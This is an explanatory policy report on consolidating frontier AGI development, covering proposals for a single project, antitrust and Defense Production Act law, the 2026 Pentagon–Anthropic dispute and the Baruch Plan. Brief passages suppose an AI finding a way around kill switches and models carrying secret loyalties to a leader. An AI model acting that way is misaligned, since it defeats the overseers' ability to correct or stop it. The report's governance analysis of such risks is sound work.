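Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its author calls work in progress, considers a more extreme possibility. It assumes that people can make AGI do what they intend. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the AGI followed, and by default the project's board would have the final say. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. It might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army, or disarm other countries without bloodshed. Nobody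 could then force its leaders to give power back, though they could still choose to.

If this is a serious possibility, Forethought would rather have governments lead the project than a private company. An AGI that obeyed a company's chief executive could make him a dictator. One that followed the company's normal rules would leave power with its largest shareholders, unless the chief executive outwitted or ignored them. Companies have never had to govern political power, while democracy is at least the best method people have tried. Forethought also expects that a government would eventually take over a private project, in a hurry and without its allies.

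It argues that control by several governments would be better than control by one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to share so much power with the whole world. A survey of 24 countries found that 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

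Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions of people to everyone increases it only about tenfold. This way of counting makes it easy to overlook the billions who would live under a world government without a vote. They would get a share of the benefits and a promise to respect their countries' sovereignty, but would have little power to enforce either.

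The project would fix each country's voting power in advance. Otherwise a country might gain votes by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. The overall arrangement would be temporary, since people might design a better government with more time to think and AI's help.

The note does not claim that a government-led coalition is best overall. It says a private company is the least likely type of developer to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do this to a government, and other countries would have even less chance of restraining a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain. So a coalition might be a better world government than a company, but it would also be more likely to become one. Forethought's argument is therefore most useful to people who think some project will gain overwhelming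 power whatever anyone does.

### Who could enforce the rules

Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. Neither Brundage nor MacAskill has a complete answer. Kill switches might work if the members used them before the AI could find a way around them. Employees could refuse to take part in a coup, but their refusal would matter less as AI took over more of their work.

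The best protection is probably to keep outsiders from falling too far behind. The project could give several governments copies of its models, or share models nearly as good as its best with companies, as the Pre-Training Project would. Outsiders could then use capable AI of their own to check what the project was doing. But every extra copy of the weights would give thieves another place to attack.

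Separate labs would have a similar problem if one pulled far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest closely overseeing the leader from outside and requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gap represents about 17 months of growth, or less if we also count improvements in algorithms. The limit would apply even if the leader suddenly became much faster, because it is based on effective compute rather than time.

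A government would still have to make the leader sell its weights. If the leader had already become more powerful than the government, this rule would be no easier to enforce than a merged project's duties. Having several labs helps mainly before that point, when the government could still act, because competitors would want the weights and would probably notice and complain if the leader withheld them.

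### Davidson and Hadshar's verdict

Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They don't expect a merger to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by much. They think China would speed up in response, and that governments could probably secure several labs and limit the harm from competition between them.

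They would change their minds if adequate security required a centralised project, if regulation was very unlikely to reduce racing between the labs, or if a merger gave the United States a much longer lead over China. They would also reconsider if someone designed a project that could reliably sell advanced AI services and prevent a coup, but they haven't seen a convincing design. If centralisation were inevitable, they would prefer to start early on a good version.

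Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion also depends on how likely they think a disaster is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and they admit that they haven't modelled how to weigh it against concentrated power. If a merger would halve that risk, someone who put it at 8 per cent would expect the merger to reduce it by four percentage points, which a higher risk of dictatorship could easily outweigh. Someone who put it at 40 per cent would expect a reduction of 20 points, and might reasonably favour the merger even if they accepted everything else the two say about power.

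They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be accountable and have strong checks, or it could give unchecked power to a small group with friends in government. Regulating several labs could prevent disasters, or could waste time and fail to prevent them. Either way, much would depend on the US government doing its job well. This is a problem for people who favor a merger on the grounds that the government can't regulate the labs, since the same government would probably have the most influence over the merged project.

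### Whether a public lab would spread power

A joint project that worked alongside the private labs would keep them as rivals, but it might just add another powerful actor. If the White House ran a public frontier lab and kept its best models secret, the president could have the kind of exclusive access *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Private labs with similar models would then be an important check on the government.

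A lab that answered to several countries would spread power more widely, because governments that now rent AI from American companies would have an alternative. The lab would have to be fairly close to the frontier for this to matter much. If it published its models' weights, many more people would benefit and nobody could later cut them off, but criminals could download the models too. Public data centres such as the EU's gigafactories would spread access to chips without creating another organisation that controlled a frontier model.

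A public lab could also employ experts who don't depend on the companies for their jobs. These experts could look for secret loyalties in private models, and the government could use the lab's own models to help. The lab could do this without winning the race, but it would need access to the private models and enough skill to understand them. It would also need some independence from the head of government, who might otherwise be able to stop it from investigating a model secretly loyal to him.

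## Could governments and companies bring a consolidated project about?

The labs could merge voluntarily, or a government could buy them, seize them or direct them under emergency powers. Several governments could also agree by treaty to allow only one project. In the United States, where most frontier labs are, the government has much more legal power to reward or punish a lab than to force it to merge with its competitors.

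### Merging by choice

Two American antitrust laws could block a voluntary merger. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Neither law has an exception for safety, as Brundage notes.

The US authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Four labs of equal size would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Under their 2023 guidelines, the authorities presume a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. Merging two of the four labs would add 1,250 points, and merging all four would bring the total to 10,000, the highest possible score.

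A president who wanted the merger could tell federal officials not to challenge it, but states and private parties could still sue. Consumers have already sued over the labs' much milder plan to slow down together. A full merger would therefore probably need an act of Congress. The labs haven't asked for one, and the waiver Anthropic proposed would cover only safety talks.

Existing law leaves more room for the early steps of Brundage's plan. Since 1984, companies that register a joint research venture have been safe from the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually claim. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those companies an antitrust defence. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It might do the same for joint work on secure data centres, but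 permanently ending competition between the frontier labs would be a much bigger step.

### Why a trillion-dollar company would join

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Reports differ on the exact value, but all put it above $1 trillion. Investors are paying for profits that Anthropic can probably earn only if it stays at the frontier, so they would want a lot in return if the company left the frontier.

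Even a fair exchange of shares would be difficult to agree on. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and fell about 27 per cent, to about $83.46, before the market opened on the second. A fall that large and fast would make it hard for a company's partners to settle how much of a joint company its shareholders should own.

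Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence, which governments might do if the industry came to look reckless. Joining would let the companies keep some influence. He also expects some of them to want the revenue and prestige, and some to decide that joining is the right thing to do. Revenue is a better reason for Nvidia, which could sell the project its chips, than for Anthropic, which would have to give up its most valuable product.

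Brundage suggests that companies make small reciprocal contributions to reduce the risk of going first. One company might give the project 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then increase its contribution to 3 per cent. If either stopped, the other could stop too and would have lost little.

This should work well for the first few rounds. But each company cooperates partly because it expects another round, and there won't be one after a merger. The last contributions would also be much harder to take back, because a company can withdraw its chips, but its partners would still know how it trains its models.

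Brundage would combine this with conditional commitments, which bind no one until enough parties have signed. A company could then promise a large contribution without fearing it would be the only one to give anything up. The difficult part is deciding how many signatories are enough. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the labs' compute at the end of 2025, with 1.9 million chips assumed for Google DeepMind and 650,000 for xAI.

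| Lab that refuses to sign | Share of the four labs' compute that the others hold | Does a pledge with an 80 per cent threshold take effect? | Does one with a 60 per cent threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 64% | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 68% | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 88% | Yes | Yes |

Under the higher threshold, either Google or OpenAI could block the project on its own and might demand special terms for signing. Under the lower one, no single lab could block it, but Google could stay outside with more than a third of the compute. The merger would then have failed at its main purpose, because the project would have a strong competitor.

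### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried about a race in the last stages of AGI development. It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical condition, it said, would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

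The promise probably no longer means much in practice. The charter is a statement of principles rather than a contract with another lab, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The company has changed a great deal since 2018, when it was a non-profit with no products to protect. It spent 2026 competing hard with Anthropic, even while the two were planning a standards body together.

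The promise is also harder to keep when several labs are almost equally advanced. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each believe that it was the careful project the others should assist. And if OpenAI agreed with a rival to stop competing, the two companies might break antitrust law.

### Buying or seizing the labs

The US government could buy the labs instead. If it forced the owners to sell, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which usually means the market price. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost about as much as six years of the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho imagined, and the government would still have to buy OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI business.

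The government would also have to pay if it took only the labs' methods, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can count as property. A ban on private frontier training might cost less, because courts often don't require compensation when a law only restricts how owners use their property, although they may if the law destroys most of its value. MAGIC's supporters would therefore have a better chance of avoiding compensation than people who want to seize the companies, but investors would still sue.

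A president probably couldn't do any of this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them without Congress.

With Congress behind it, the government can go much further. In December 1917, after the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson used a 1916 law to take control of the private railways and ran them as a single system. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earlier earnings, and the government returned the railways to them in March 1920. This is probably the best American precedent for merging competing private companies in an emergency. Unlike railway tracks, though, AI researchers could leave if they disliked the new management.

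Buying a company also doesn't merge it with its competitors. The US government owned about 60 per cent of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009, and General Motors kept competing with Ford.

### What the Defense Production Act can do

People mention the Defense Production Act more often than any other emergency law. Congress passed it in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War (Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026). Presidents can use it to give loans or promise to buy goods. In October 2026, for example, Trump said he would use it to spend $150 million on increasing fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

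A president can also put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce materials. For a joint project, this could mean first claim on Nvidia's chips and on space in data centres. Labs outside the project would get less, so the government could weaken them considerably without owning them. The original act also let the president requisition private property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The rest of the act gives him no clear power to merge companies.

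### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tested how much pressure it could put on a frontier lab. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts, Lawfare reports. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't give in by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the law allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Putting the Pentagon first in line for an existing product would be close to the act's ordinary use, but forcing a company to change the product or its terms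 would not be. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use would be unprecedented and open to challenge in court.

The administration had apparently dropped this threat by the Friday deadline. It decided instead to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. It made the designation formal in March under two laws, which let it bar military contractors from using Anthropic's models.

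Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests.

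The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

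The majority's reasoning could give the government power over other labs too, since any lab can change how its models behave by updating them. But refusing to buy from a company isn't taking it over. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, yet it kept its restrictions and its owners, and sold shares at a price that made it one of the world's most valuable companies.

The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic partly because it could buy from other labs. If it had faced a merged private project whose managers refused its terms, it would have had no other supplier and might have tried much harder to take control. So officials who worry about national security have reason to keep several suppliers, but also to want control over any project that becomes the only one.

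The dispute has probably also made a voluntary project harder to bring about. Brundage wants the government to guard the data centres and test their security, which would be awkward if the government considered one of the project's members a security risk.

### Shareholdings, confiscation and the White House accord

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing, Sam Altman said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current path, Futurism reports. Altman didn't say whether such a project would absorb OpenAI or compete with it. The journalist Casey Newton thinks Altman doesn't want the government to nationalise the labs, at least for now.

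Most plans politicians proposed in 2026 would change who profits from the labs but leave the labs competing. In June, Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the American public an ownership stake (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to be paid in shares to a public fund. A tax might let the government avoid compensating shareholders, though the companies could argue in court that it was really a seizure.

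Sanders's fund would make a later merger easier. An ordinary Anthropic shareholder gains if Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, but a fund that owned half of each company would gain much less, and it might prefer them to stop spending money competing. Whether it could make them stop would depend on its voting rights. Gary Marcus worries that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned.

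The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take the companies without paying for them. He contrasts this with France, which paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, and suggests using the Defense Production Act as leverage. Under current law, the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the act gives it no power of seizure. Even without these legal obstacles, a government that owned all the labs would still have to decide whether to merge them.

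Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to government shareholdings and profit-sharing as well as full nationalisation, because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument about officials choosing methods is stronger against a merged project, where someone has to choose them, than against a public fund without voting rights.

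The White House's measures leave the labs separate. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord that six companies signed in September as a one-page document with no enforceable duties. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the labs to report incidents. CNA reports that members of the task force met the accord's signatories, including Anthropic, on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord.

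The labs' owners also have enough political influence to resist demands much smaller than a merger. Buntz reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up a 90-day government review of new models. He cancelled the signing after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who said the review would slow American labs against China. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days. Since Trump gave way over a review, he would probably find it very hard to impose a merger unless there were a crisis.

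### Whether consolidation is inevitable

Davidson and Hadshar disagree with three arguments that the labs will merge regardless of what anyone wants: rising costs, a leader that nobody can catch, and national security.

Rising costs needn't leave only one project if revenue is high enough to pay for two. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project might still be the most efficient arrangement, but reply that markets don't always produce it. Anthropic's listing supports their argument for now, since it raised $31 billion more than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in all of 2026.

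The argument about a runaway leader is harder to dismiss. If a lab automated AI research first, it might improve its models so quickly that its competitors no longer mattered. Davidson and Hadshar think that close outside oversight and compulsory sharing of models could make this risk very low if governments did both well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. But governments would have to introduce these measures before the leader got too far ahead. The outside audits in the White House accord are voluntary, and the accord doesn't require the leader to share its models. A runaway leader would also leave one private lab in control instead of creating a joint project, and the lab's owners would have even less reason to share.

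On national security, Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to become heavily involved, but point out that it can do so through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. In 2026 the government behaved much as they describe, punishing one supplier while continuing to buy from others and negotiating promises with all of them. But this was peacetime bargaining with American companies, and a war can quickly change what Congress will accept, as it did with the railways. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong.

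### The treaty route and the Baruch Plan

An international project would need agreement between governments as well as a way to deal with the companies. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and even with a treaty, the government would have to pay for any property it took.

Governments tried something similar with nuclear energy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority. The authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

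The Soviet Union objected mainly to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. It wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, because most members of the United Nations were then friendly to Washington. Stalin already had scientists working on a bomb and probably wouldn't have accepted any plan that left him without one. In July the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific, which is unlikely to have helped the negotiations. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

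Brundage admits that his project is a lot like the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees several differences. His project would cover only frontier AI, while Baruch's authority would have controlled or inspected all nuclear fission. The AI industry also depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, priced at about $100 million each, that chip factories need to produce the most advanced chips. North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. Because companies developed AI first, Brundage also hopes that governments will be less inclined to treat it as a weapon.

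The concentrated supply chain would make a treaty easier to enforce, at least until China can make equally good chips, but it doesn't settle who gives something up first. If China had to stop frontier training while an American-led project continued, it would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the project's shares, so China would also have good reason to fear being outvoted. Conditional commitments could help, because both countries would stop at the same time. But each would have to trust the inspections, and the two governments only resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, after a break of about two years.

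AI is harder to control than nuclear energy in other ways. Inspectors can measure uranium stocks, but a copy of a model's weights fits on ordinary storage drives, which makes it easier to hide. A joint AI project would also have to persuade the labs' shareholders, an obstacle Baruch did not face.

### What a complementary project needs

A complementary project could start with one willing government and a budget. It wouldn't have to compensate investors or get Congress to suspend antitrust law, and a lab that disliked it could ignore it. In 1987, 14 American chip companies set up Sematech, a joint research body that got about half its money from the US government, and they kept competing with one another. The EU is funding its gigafactories without buying any AI companies.

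A joint project would still need things that are hard to get. A public frontier lab would need a budget that grew almost as fast as the private labs' spending, and freedom to pay researchers far more than most public bodies do. A testing institute would need a law giving it access to the labs' models, and the labs' successful opposition to the 90-day review suggests they might fight such a law. A public data centre needs only money, power and chips, which is probably why governments have made the most progress on data centres.

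Starting this way would only postpone the legal obstacles to a merger. Belfield's partnership could go through its first three phases without absorbing any labs, but in the fourth it would need the same permission from Congress and agreement with shareholders as any other consolidated project.
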